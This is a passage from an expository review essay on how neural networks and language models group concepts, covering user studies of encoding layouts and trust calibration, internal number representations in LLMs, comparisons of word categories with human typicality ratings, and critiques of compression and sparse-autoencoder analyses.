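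The explanation fits the target task well, but the intersection task supports only half of it. Sketches were clearly better for choosing, but points beat sketches for reading by 68% to 61%, based on 40 answers for points and 110 for sketches. The researchers report the ASP points as better than every other network here at p < 0.1, meaning a gap this large would appear by luck less than one time in ten. Yet the next-best network, with 50 answers, is only 6 percentage points behind, which is well within the range of chance in a simple comparison of the two percentages.

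With the prototype network, people got 5% of 130 answers right, less than half the 12.5% or so expected from guessing. They may have found a pattern in the worked examples and confidently misapplied it.

### Drawing an encoding from scratch

In another survey, participants made their own encodings with a computer mouse, clicking to place a point or dragging to draw a sketch. The researchers then passed these encodings to the classifier. ASP networks correctly labeled 99% of 70 encodings on the parity task with the parity layout, and 70% on the digit task with the keypad layout.

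The 99% is much higher than the 61% that people managed when choosing between two ready-made encodings from the same layout. The difference is probably due to a shortcut that drawing allowed, not to a much better understanding of the layout. When drawing, a participant could find a worked example with the right label and click on the same spot. In the choosing surveys, none of the options matched an example.

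For this reason Tucker and colleagues treat the drawing survey as a proof of concept and do not use it to compare methods. The drawing tool would have skewed a comparison anyway, because it could only fill a pixel completely or leave it blank. That suited ASP networks, which had learned black lines, better than OSP networks, which had learned greyer sketches.

One sketch does suggest that the participant who drew it was doing more than exploiting the classifier. A short mark near position 0 would probably have gotten the right label, but the participant drew a long line that followed the original movement, and the network labeled it correctly. The researchers conclude that participants encoded movements in much the same way as the networks, but a single example is weak evidence for that.

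### Foreseeing the machine's errors

The last test measured trust calibration. Participants saw an input with the network's encoding of it and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the network would label it correctly. After each answer, they learned whether it had. Five of the ten questions used inputs that the network got wrong. Digit classifiers normally fail much less often, but a survey with a realistic share of errors would need hundreds of questions to show whether people could foresee the errors.

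The instructions compared the machine's encodings to a foreign language. In the digit version, an X on a map marked the machine's encoding of an image, and coloured dots showed the labels it had given to other images. Someone who saw a handwritten 8 and an X among the dots for 7 had good reason to expect the machine to mislabel the image.

The researchers scored the answers by coding each machine success as 1 and each failure as 0, then fitting a straight line that predicts this number from the person's confidence. The trust coefficient is the line's slope multiplied by 100. A person who gives 100 to every success and 0 to every failure scores 1. A person who gives 100 to four of the five successes and one of the five failures, and 0 to the rest, scores 0.6, which is the difference between the machine's 80% success rate on cases rated 100 and its 20% success rate on cases rated 0. Ratings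 unrelated to the machine's performance give a coefficient near 0.

The coefficient can exceed 1, which is supposed to be a perfect score. Someone who cautiously rates every success 60 and every failure 40 would score 5. A high value therefore shows that confidence and correctness rise together, but it doesn't show that the ratings work as probabilities.

In the table, bold marks coefficients significantly above zero (p < 0.05).

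| Task | ASP, keypad or points | ASP, parity or sketches | OSP | Unguided network | Prototype network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | 0.24 (keypad) | **0.56** (parity) | **0.49** (parity) | 0.06 | **0.37** |
| Digit | **0.47** (keypad) | 0.01 (parity) | 0.18 (keypad) | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Intersection | −0.04 (points) | 0.39 (sketches) | −0.13 (sketches) | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Target | −0.02 (points) | **0.43** (sketches) | 0.04 (points) | 0.11 | 0.26 |

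The two digit layouts give the clearest evidence in the study that the best grouping depends on the task. Parity clusters had the highest coefficient for parity but practically zero for digits, where the keypad did best. An 8 that the machine mistakes for a 6 still lands among the even numbers, so parity clusters give little warning of that error. Sketches were the only layout that helped people foresee errors about targets, and their result on the intersection task was weaker (p < 0.1).

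People who could read a network's output well could not always tell when the network was wrong. They read the unguided network's parity encodings correctly 75% of the time, but their confidence was almost unrelated to whether the network was right. Points were the best layout for reading targets but did not help people foresee the network's errors about them, possibly because a point shows which target the network will name, and the person still has to work out from the movement whether that target is correct. A sketch can be compared directly with the movement, and a distorted sketch is a sign that the network may be wrong.

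In a further analysis, Tucker and colleagues found that the kind of encoding people saw significantly changed their overall confidence on all four tasks. It significantly changed how well their confidence separated successes from failures on only two, the parity and digit tasks. An encoding therefore risks making people more trusting without making them better at telling successes from failures.

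The feedback after every question may have raised the coefficients. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people who repeatedly see an AI system's stated confidence alongside its results learn to correct for a misleading signal, adjusting a little after each trial. Participants here could have done something similar over ten questions. Feedback doesn't explain why some layouts worked better than others, because participants received it with every layout. But people who rarely learn whether the machine was right might do worse with all of them.

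### How much the numbers can support

The choosing, reading and trust surveys together collected almost 6,000 answers, but these are spread over 64 combinations of task, network and survey, with 40 to 280 answers in each. The keypad's 68% on the digit task comes from 50 answers, or about five completed surveys. Even if all 50 were independent, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. They are not independent, because each person gave about ten answers, and someone who misreads the map will misread it repeatedly.

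In six of the eight comparisons in the choosing and reading surveys, the researchers call one network significantly better than all the rest, but four of these results reached only p < 0.1. All six winners were ASP networks, which is more convincing than any single result. The two comparisons without a winner were both on parity, a task easy enough for most networks to do well.

The worked examples also limit the conclusion, because with them the surveys measured how quickly people can learn a layout, which is what matters for training a human partner, and not whether the layout matches categories people already had. That match is harder to assume for hand movements than for digits, since few people already picture reaching movements as rays on a plane. Tucker and colleagues propose letting participants design their own layouts in future studies, which would test the match directly.

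### Later studies with people

A follow-up study supports the finding that the right grouping depends on the task. Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, trained networks on small pictures of clothing and gradually made their groupings coarser. At a coarse setting, T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses merged into one group. The networks were then retrained to sort clothes into tops, shoes and everything else, and with only one labeled example per class, a fairly coarse network was the easiest to retrain. A very detailed network needed more examples, and a very coarse one had lost distinctions the task required.

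The researchers then asked 80 people to pick the best of four versions for that sorting task. Among those who saw pictures of the network's prototypes, 55% picked the right version, compared with 10% of those who saw only a graph of its error during training. Guessing would give 25%, so the graph was misleading. Many people chose the version with the lowest error, which was too detailed. Each group had only 20 people, and prototypes from an older type of network didn't help reliably. Still, people could recognise a suitable grouping without having designed it. The categories again came from the researchers, who had put dresses in "everything else" although the network grouped them with shirts.

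The closest confirmation of the trust result is *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023). The researchers worked with agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and made each decision depend on similarity to examples that people had chosen. In a user study, these agents led to better trust calibration and task performance than opaque agents or standard explanation methods did.

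The agents may perform just as well without a person picking the examples. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) had a program select them from the agent's own latent space, and the agents performed as well as those with hand-picked examples. Equal performance doesn't show that people would understand both kinds of agent equally well, and asking people which examples they prefer might not show it either. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) found that the formats people liked best for a language model's reasoning were not the ones that best helped them check it.

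Shah and Kenny have since applied the idea to a real self-driving car, using named concepts instead of a spatial layout. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a module that translates the car's internal representation into phrases such as "close to cyclist" and makes the last part of the driving network use those concepts to determine what the car does. In trials on a private track, the car kept stopping for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed it had detected him. The explanations showed that it hadn't. Its planned path would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency brake had stopped the car. With the explanations, the driver could better predict what the car would do in surprising situations, and larger online simulations with non-experts gave similar results.

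Human concepts can also lead people to trust a machine too much. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested classifiers that identify human-named concepts and then use them to choose a label. Experts who could see the concepts but not correct them agreed with the machine 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. Experts who could correct the concepts were more accurate, and their trust was better justified. When lay participants made corrections, they agreed with the machine more in every group, but their accuracy improved only with the less accurate model.

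## Numbers in language models

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, so it receives numbers as written characters. The characters 911 can stand for a quantity, an emergency line or a model of car, and a reader must tell which from the context. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested how models group numbers given this ambiguity. They asked six models from 2024 to rate, from 0 to 1, the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, which took a million questions per model. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion weights.

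The range stops at 999 because many models read each number up to that size as a single token, one of the units into which they divide text. Such a model does not receive the digits separately, so any sensitivity to shared digits comes from what it has learned about the tokens.

### Closeness in size and in spelling

The researchers compared the ratings with two distances. Levenshtein distance treats numbers as strings of characters. It counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. Log-linear distance treats them as quantities:

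d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

This equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. (A tiny added constant makes the formula work for 0.) The two distances can disagree completely:

| Pair | Levenshtein distance | Log-linear distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 199 and 200 | 3 | 0.005 |
| 199 and 999 | 1 | 0.80 |

Log-linear distance depends on the ratio between two numbers, so 10 and 20 are 0.5 apart while 500 and 510 are only 0.02 apart. This reflects a long-standing finding in psychology that people distinguish large quantities less finely than small ones. Log-linear distance is the study's only measure of how people compare numbers, and Marjieh and colleagues took it from earlier work without testing anyone. It covers only size, but people also learn to group numbers as odd or even, and someone asked without warning about 199 and 999 might well mention the nines.

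The models' ratings reflected both distances. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each distance accounts for, averaged over the six models. In two conditions, the prompt marked the numbers with "int" or "str", which programmers use for integers and strings.

| Marking in the prompt | Log-linear alone | Levenshtein alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 21% | 73% |
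| Integer | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| String | 41% | 31% | 62% |

Marking the numbers changed how much log-linear distance and Levenshtein distance each contributed to the models' ratings, but both always contributed. The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With no marking, log-linear distance accounted for 78% of the variation in the larger Llama's ratings and Levenshtein distance for 11%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 43% and 36%.

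Three of the models also rated numbers in base 8 and base 4, where 27 becomes 123 (1 × 16 + 2 × 4 + 3). Spelling mattered in every base. In base 4, Levenshtein distance accounted for 37% of the variation in the larger Llama's ratings, slightly more than log-linear distance at 34%. The model's training data probably contained few base-4 numbers, and comparing characters doesn't require knowing the base. However, numbers are also longer in base 4, which gives Levenshtein distance more room to vary.

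The researchers looked inside the smaller Llama with probes, which are simple formulas trained to read one property from a network's internal numbers. They trained one probe for each distance on 9,500 pairs and tested both on 250,000. The log-linear probe's readings had a correlation of 0.92 with the true log-linear distance, and the string probe's had a correlation of 0.65 with the true Levenshtein distance. Each probe's readings also correlated with the other distance, at 0.39 and 0.53. Some overlap is expected because numbers that share digits tend to be similar in size, but the two distances correlate at only 0.27, so the higher correlations suggest that the model partly mixes them.

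In a final, practical test, the models had to choose which of two test tubes held a compound at a concentration closer to a target, for example 685 or 791 parts per million for a target of 785. With three-digit numbers, the smaller Llama chose the wrong tube, whose digits looked more like the target's, 37% of the time, the larger Llama 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five digits, the rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.41%. GPT-4o almost never made this mistake, even though its similarity ratings had followed the numbers' spelling much more closely than the larger Llama's. Answers to a general question about similarity were therefore a poor guide to how a model would compare concentrations.

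Changing a single word can also change how models group numbers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, had 12 models compare the numbers from 1525 to 2524, calling them either "numbers" or "years". The similarity ratings for "numbers" mostly followed log-linear distance. When the same numbers were called "years", the larger models tended to rate them as more alike the further they were from the present, around 2025.

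### Patterns that repeat

Neither distance has a place for parity. By size, the nearest neighbours of 12 are 11 and 13, which are both odd. A separate line of research has found parity by looking for patterns that repeat as one counts upwards. A pattern with period T puts the number n on a circle at

( cos(2πn / T), sin(2πn / T) )

With a period of 2, even numbers land on one side of the circle and odd numbers on the opposite side. With a period of 10, the circle works like a clock face with ten marks, where 7, 17 and 27 share a mark, so the position gives the last digit. With a period of 5, numbers ending in 2 and 7 share a mark.

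Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found strong patterns with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2-XL, an older model they had trained further on addition. (Fourier analysis is the standard way to split a signal into repeating waves.) The period of 2.5 separates numbers into the same groups as the period of 5, because it repeats exactly twice every five numbers.

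The model also had slow waves, which track a number's approximate size, and it computed the size of a sum separately from its last digit. Removing the slow waves from the layers that process each token independently cut accuracy from 99.7% to 36%. The wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Removing the fast waves from the layers that carry information between tokens cut accuracy to 78%, with errors smaller than 6.

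Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the circles with a straight line. They modelled the internal state for a number *a* as

h(a) = C × [a, and cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a table of fitted weights. Moving along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, like a spiral staircase. The researchers propose that a model adds two numbers by turning these circles like clock hands. For 27 + 35, the ten-mark clock goes from 7 forward by 5 and stops at 2, the two-mark clock combines odd with odd to get even, and the hundred-mark clock stops at 62.

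To check that the helix mattered, the researchers gave a model called GPT-J a sum and replaced its state for the first number with a helix approximation of a different number. At the best layer, this raised the model's score for the new sum's answer by 7.2 points. Using the real state for the different number raised it by 8.3 points, and using a general-purpose summary with as many dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.1. The helix did worse than that summary on three other tasks, including whole-number division, so it does not capture everything the model represents about numbers. The researchers also couldn't isolate the step that turns the clocks, and the evidence for the method was weaker in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1.

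In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from three families and found that the waves these models use to represent numbers shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. Probes built around waves could also read numbers from ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking, usually with more than 90% accuracy.

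### When a wave is not yet a category

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Convergent Evolution* that a model can have a wave of period 2 without sorting numbers into odd and even. The wave shows only that odd and even numbers have different average positions. For example, suppose an encoder puts the numbers from 0 to 5 on a line at 0, 1, 5, 6, 10 and 11. The odd numbers are on average 1 unit further along, but no single cutoff separates them from the even ones.

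Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same text and used probes to sort numbers by parity and by last digit, with scores from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect sorting. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, scored 96 for parity and 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older design, had an even stronger wave of period 10 but scored close to 0 on both. The waves appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text.

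Accuracy at sorting numbers by their remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9 was near chance in every network. The groups that did form follow from writing numbers in base 10. Networks trained on addition in base 15 instead formed groups based on 3, 5 and 15. People may well share the networks' bias, because anyone who reads decimal numbers can spot an even number at a glance but has to work to recognise a multiple of 3, though both are equally sound mathematical categories.

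### Several groupings in one space

The digit networks described earlier had only two dimensions, so one layout filled the space. GPT-J's internal states have 4,096 dimensions, which leaves room for many groupings at once. Four numbers are enough to show how they differ:

| Part of the helix | How it groups 12, 13, 52 and 57 |
| --- | --- |
| Line (size) | 12 with 13, and 52 with 57 |
| Period 2 (parity) | 12 with 52, and 13 with 57 |
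| Period 5 | 12 with 52 and 57, and 13 alone |
| Period 10 (last digit) | 12 with 52, and 13 and 57 each alone |

No single grouping of numbers is the real one. The clusters an observer sees depend on the direction examined, much as a spiral staircase looks like a circle from above and a zigzag from the side. Measuring distance across the whole space still favors some groupings, because the largest parts of the representation contribute most to the total. In GPT-J, the circles that represent numbers tend to be larger for longer periods, so parity, which has a period of two, adds little to the distance. A similarity table for the whole space might therefore not show parity, even though a probe would find it.

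Such a space can match human categories in some ways and not in others. A model can group numbers by size and parity, as people do, and also put 199 close to 999. Researchers therefore have to name the grouping they are looking for and show that the network's states contain it. The failures with 3, 7 and 9 ease the worry that a probe with thousands of dimensions to choose from could find almost any grouping, since the same kind of probe found nothing when the grouping was absent.

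The network may also contain a grouping without using it. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a separate circle with ten positions for each digit of a number. They turned one of the circles halfway round, which should change 375 into 325, and asked Llama 3 8B to add 0. The model gave the intended number 10% to 15% of the time and came close about half the time, so it uses the circles, though probably along with something else. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a similar test on newer models doing a counting task. Probes detected the period-10 pattern in all of them, but turning it changed at most 6 of 180 answers per model, and never to the intended number. Whether a grouping that matches a human category affects a model's answers may thus depend on the task.

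### Errors that people would not expect

None of these studies asked people to predict a model's mistakes, so which mistakes would surprise a user is a matter of judgment. Someone who thinks of numbers as quantities would expect a wrong sum to be close to the correct one. Levy and Geva give the example of 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, where a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. A user who checks only the last digit would miss both of the more likely errors.

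In GPT-J, 74% of wrong numerical answers to two-number sums were off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were no more common when the last digits called for a carry, which is evidence against a forgotten carry, the cause a teacher would suspect. They trace the error to the final step, where a pattern that repeats every 10 numbers raises the scores of the right answer and also of the numbers 10 above and below it. An error that looks human can therefore have a different cause, and reminding the model to carry would probably not fix this one.

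Language models can also make unexpected errors when comparing numbers. People find it easier to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are far apart. But when Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on pairs that differed in one digit, it got 6% wrong when that was the units digit and 8% wrong when it was the hundreds digit. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that rate 9.11 as larger than 9.9, and attributes this to the way they process the parts after the decimal point, as the separate tokens 11 and 9.

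The same problem affects embedding models, which turn texts into points so that search programs can find similar ones. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models and found that in 19, similarity followed the spelling of numbers more closely than their value. Two widely used models put 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. Newer and larger models were not clearly better, and reweighting the dimensions to favour value helped only slightly. An engineer searching for a 3-metre beam could therefore get poor matches, even from a program that handles ordinary words well.

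A model can also get a comparison wrong even when its internal states contain the right answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Probes of seven models with 7 or 8 billion weights found the right answer more than 90% of the time, but the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. The much larger GPT-4.1 got 94% right. All the smaller models had compared numbers in matching notation perfectly, so a user who tested them on 570 and 580 would not have discovered the problem. Further training on mixed notation raised the smaller models' average from 57% to 92%, and training that also rewarded a clearer internal comparison raised it to 95%.

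## Word categories in language models

Researchers mostly had to assume how people group numbers, but for everyday nouns they can use judgments that psychologists collected in the 1970s. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three of these collections and compared them with the internal states of more than 40 language models. Two are Rosch's, with 48 items from 1973 and 552 from 1975. The third has 449 items and is by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978), who studied the blurred edges of categories. For example, a dress is a typical item of clothing, while a bandaid is a poor one. Together the collections have 1,049 items in 34 categories. People rated how well each item fitted its category, but the psychologists had chosen the categories and the items.

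### Sorting words into clusters

A language model starts with a table that gives every token a fixed list of numbers. Its layers then revise those numbers based on the surrounding text. Shani and colleagues used both a word's numbers from the table and the revised numbers each layer produced when the model read a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin." If a word consisted of several tokens, they averaged the tokens' numbers.

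They then sorted the words with k-means, a standard clustering method. It places centres among the points, assigns each word to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its words, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. They set the number of centres to the number of human categories.

They scored the match with adjusted mutual information. Suppose a model sorts the words robin, sparrow, chair and table into two clusters. If the birds are in one and the furniture is in the other, a word's cluster reveals its human category, which is one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If robin is with chair and sparrow is with table, the cluster reveals nothing about the category. Even random clusters of a long list share a little information with the human categories by chance, so the measure subtracts the amount expected by chance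 and rescales the rest. Identical groupings score 1, and groupings that match no better than chance score about 0.

Every model beat chance, and scores at the best layer were around 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size. BERT learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas most current models predict the next word from the words before it. OLMo-7B, which also predicts the next word, learned its categories early, and its score rose from near 0 to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

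The test made broad agreement fairly easy to reach. All the words came from the categories being tested, and the researchers gave k-means the right number of clusters, so the result doesn't show that a model would divide the words into that many groups on its own. The researchers also used the human categories to pick each model's best layer.

The size of the match is uncertain too. Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 for the input tables alone, but no model in their appendix scores above 0.29. The appendix also lists negative values for a related measure that cannot go below zero, so it may contain errors. These figures cover only the input tables, so they don't directly contradict the 0.55.

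### Robins, penguins and the word "bird"

Shani and colleagues also tested whether the models matched people on typicality. They measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated these similarities with people's typicality ratings. The table gives the rank correlations for the input embeddings of five models.

| Model | 48 items (1973) | 552 items (1975) | 449 items (1978) |
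| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| CLIP, text half | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The correlations for most models that generate text stayed below 0.2. The 0.38 the researchers quote for BERT comes from the shortest list, and BERT did worse on the other two. Word2Vec, a 2013 program that places each word at a single point based on the words that tend to appear near it, scored best on the longer lists. CLIP, which learned to match captions with photographs, did best on the shortest list. The correlations were mostly lower still at the layers that separated the categories best, where BERT's fell to between −0.12 and 0.15.

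Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure. That may be right, but their test could have missed structure the models do have.

The cosine between a word and its category name is a questionable measure of typicality. TechTalks' *Why LLMs don’t think like you* (2025) quotes a caveat from an earlier version of the study that a word's closeness to its category label may depend on different things from human typicality. "Robin" and "bird" could be far apart simply because writers use specific and general names in different sentences. A test closer to Rosch's findings would check whether "robin" is near the names of other birds. The study's main text describes the cosine with the category name, but the caption of the results table describes the cosine with the centre of the cluster, so it is not entirely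 clear which one the study used.

The researchers also seem to have calculated one correlation for each whole list, rather than one per category. They mark a correlation of 0.086 on the 552-item list as statistically significant, which would take about 520 items, far more than any single category contains. Pooling categories can hide a good match. Suppose people rate apple and car as equally typical of their categories, and fig and sled as equally atypical. A model gives cosines with "fruit" of 0.6 for apple and 0.5 for fig, and cosines with "vehicle" of 0.3 for car and 0.2 for sled. It ranks the words within each category in the same order as people do, but the correlation over all four words is only 0.45, because the fruits are closer to their label than the vehicles are to theirs.

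The models also had less context than the people did. Rosch's participants knew they were judging how good an example of a bird a robin was, whereas the models were given "This is a robin" with no mention of birds. The experiments on context showed that a comparison can change when people know what it is about. The input table has even less context, and it often holds only fragments of a word. Llama's table splits the average item into 2.2 tokens, so its point for a word is often an average of pieces that mean little separately. Fragments probably don't fully explain the lower scores, though, since Gemma splits words no more than BERT does and still scored lower on all three lists.

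The study needed access to internal states, which excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. The largest model tested had 72 billion weights. In English, larger models did not match human categories better, so these results give no evidence that size alone would help. When the researchers translated the lists into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models did match better, perhaps because they had seen more text in those languages. In every language, the models still matched human typicality only weakly.

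Researchers can include closed models by asking them for typicality ratings, as psychologists asked people. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) prefer questioning models to examining their internal states, even for open models, because no general method identifies which states to compare with human knowledge. They found that models trained to follow instructions gave more human-like similarity judgments. But a model's answers may not reflect the distances between its internal representations, as GPT-4o's answers about numbers and concentrations have already suggested.

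Researchers can also find mismatches by questioning models. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, built three networks linking about 12,000 English words, one from free associations (doctor and sick), one from definitions and one from category relations (doctor and neurologist). In the human data, the three networks were distinct enough that none could replace another. In data from two small models, they overlapped more, which the researchers take as a sign that the models lack separate knowledge of how categories nest. However, only the associations in the human data came from ordinary people. The definitions and category relations came from WordNet, a reference database, so the study partly compared the models with a dictionary.

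### Are human categories less efficient?

Shani and colleagues also claim that language models compress meaning more efficiently than people do. Categories save effort by letting one word stand for many things, but they lose detail. The researchers combined these two costs in one score:

L = I + β × D

I = log₂ n − (1 / n) × Σ n_c log₂ n_c

n is the number of words, and n_c is the number in category c. I is the information, in bits, that a word's category gives about which word it is. D is the spread, the average squared distance between a word and the centre of its category. β is the weight given to the spread, which the researchers set to 1 for their main comparison. A lower L is better. Putting every word in one category reduces I to zero but usually creates a large spread, while giving each word its own category removes the spread but raises I to log₂ n bits.

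Suppose a model places four words on a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 4 and seal at 5. People would group the three birds together, but k-means with two clusters would group the penguin with the seal.

| Grouping | Bits (I) | Spread (D) | L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robin, sparrow and penguin; seal | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and seal | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

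The human grouping looks much less efficient. Suppose instead that people set the words' positions, moving the penguin to 2 and leaving the others where they were. The human grouping would then win, scoring 1.31 against 2.25 for the other grouping.

Shani and colleagues always used word positions from a model, both to score the human categories and to find the k-means clusters they compared them with. K-means reduces the spread, which is one of the two terms in L, so for the same number of clusters, the human categories could beat a successful k-means run only by using fewer bits. The models' clusters had lower scores at every number of clusters the researchers tried, but a gap in that direction would be likely even if people's categories were perfectly efficient for people. Much of this result may just repeat the earlier finding that the two groupings differ.

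The bit count, too, is only an indirect measure of human thought. It depends only on the sizes of the categories, which reflect how many words Rosch and the others put on their lists. Ten categories need the most bits, log₂ 10 or about 3.3, when they are all the same size. If Rosch had listed 200 birds and only a handful of vegetables, human categories would have needed fewer bits, even though people's idea of a bird would have been the same. The balance between bits and spread is also somewhat arbitrary, because doubling every distance in a model's space quadruples the spread without changing the bits.

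A fairer test would also score both groupings in a space built from human similarity judgments. If the model's clusters still scored higher, the claim would be much stronger.

Shani and colleagues suggest that the apparent inefficiency helps people think flexibly. In support, they report no clear relationship between L and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, among 13 models (a correlation of −0.20). This result fits their view, but it could also mean that L does not measure what makes categories useful. It is not direct evidence about human flexibility, because only models took the exam.

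Other researchers have come close to the opposite conclusion about people, that their categories are efficient. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, argue that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same principle that makes human categories efficient, although some leading models produced simpler systems. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues had earlier described the way languages name colours as efficient compression. Whether categories are efficient depends on what they have to preserve, and it is odd to judge people's categories by how well they preserve the spread of points in a language model.

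Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured compression against the task that language models actually train for. They compare a model to an MP3 file, which saves space by dropping sounds that people can't hear. A language model can similarly drop information about the text it has read if that information doesn't help to predict the text that follows. Their measure is

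optimality = information about the following text / information about the preceding text

where both terms refer to what the model's internal states carry. A ratio of 1 would mean that everything the model kept was useful for prediction. As the 7-billion-weight OLMo2 trained, it first took in more information of both kinds and later discarded some of what it didn't need, moving closer to 1. Smaller models struggled to compress in this later phase. Across six families of models, a higher ratio went with better results on six benchmarks, whereas L had no clear relationship with the one exam that Shani and colleagues checked.

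The two studies can therefore both describe models as good compressors without confirming each other. A model that stopped distinguishing robins from penguins would have less spread within its bird category, which would lower its L if nothing else changed. But it would predict text less well, because a sentence about a penguin is much more likely to mention ice than one about a robin. Compression in Conklin and colleagues' sense favors keeping such differences. However, they mostly considered one token at a time in their main estimates, and they did not compare the models' categories with human ones.

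### Looking for the concepts inside

A typicality structure might exist in a model without showing up in a single distance between two words. Researchers often look for such hidden structure with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoders described earlier squeeze an input into a shorter list, whereas a sparse autoencoder turns a model's internal state into a much longer one in which almost every number is zero. It approximates the state as a sum:

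state ≈ constant + f₁ × direction₁ + f₂ × direction₂ + …

Each direction is a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards copying the state accurately with few features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, so that "penguin" might activate features for birds, swimming and cold places.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated Shani and colleagues' tests with these features. They treated each word as the set of features it activates and measured the similarity of two words as the number of features both activate, divided by the number that at least one of them activates. If "robin" activates bird, small, flying and garden, and "penguin" activates bird, swimming and cold, they share one of six features, so their similarity is 0.17. The measure resembles Tversky's, and it produced sensible groups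 of ordinary text, such as a group of passages about political conferences.

The features still did not improve the models' match with people. In the main test, on a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, they recovered human categories slightly less well than the raw states did. Their correlations with human typicality were near zero in most categories. Bolik and colleagues calculated these correlations separately for each category, so pooling cannot explain the poor match here. Similarities based on the features were closer to the model's own distances than to human ratings.

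They then tested whether features combine the way concepts seem to. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add a feature or two and leave the rest in place. They tested 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, and features that a noun activated on its own often disappeared when an adjective came before it. Features had added up properly in an artificial test, where the researchers knew which ones had gone into each state. Some losses in a real model may be reasonable, since a broken shovel is less useful for digging, but it's harder to see why adding a colour should remove features.

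This is fairly strong evidence against the simple hope that breaking a state into readable features would uncover human typicality. However, the researchers recorded only whether a feature was active, not how strongly. Typicality is a matter of degree, and this test could not distinguish a model in which "robin" activated the bird feature twice as strongly as "penguin" from one in which both words activated it equally.

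Feature labels can also be misleadingly precise. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the same model got different features. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection to religion.

### One neuron, one concept?

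Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because researchers believed that single neurons were unreadable. A neuron here is one of the numbers a layer computes from the input. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron to save room, an idea known as superposition.

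In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that that view, which he had helped to spread, was mostly wrong. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

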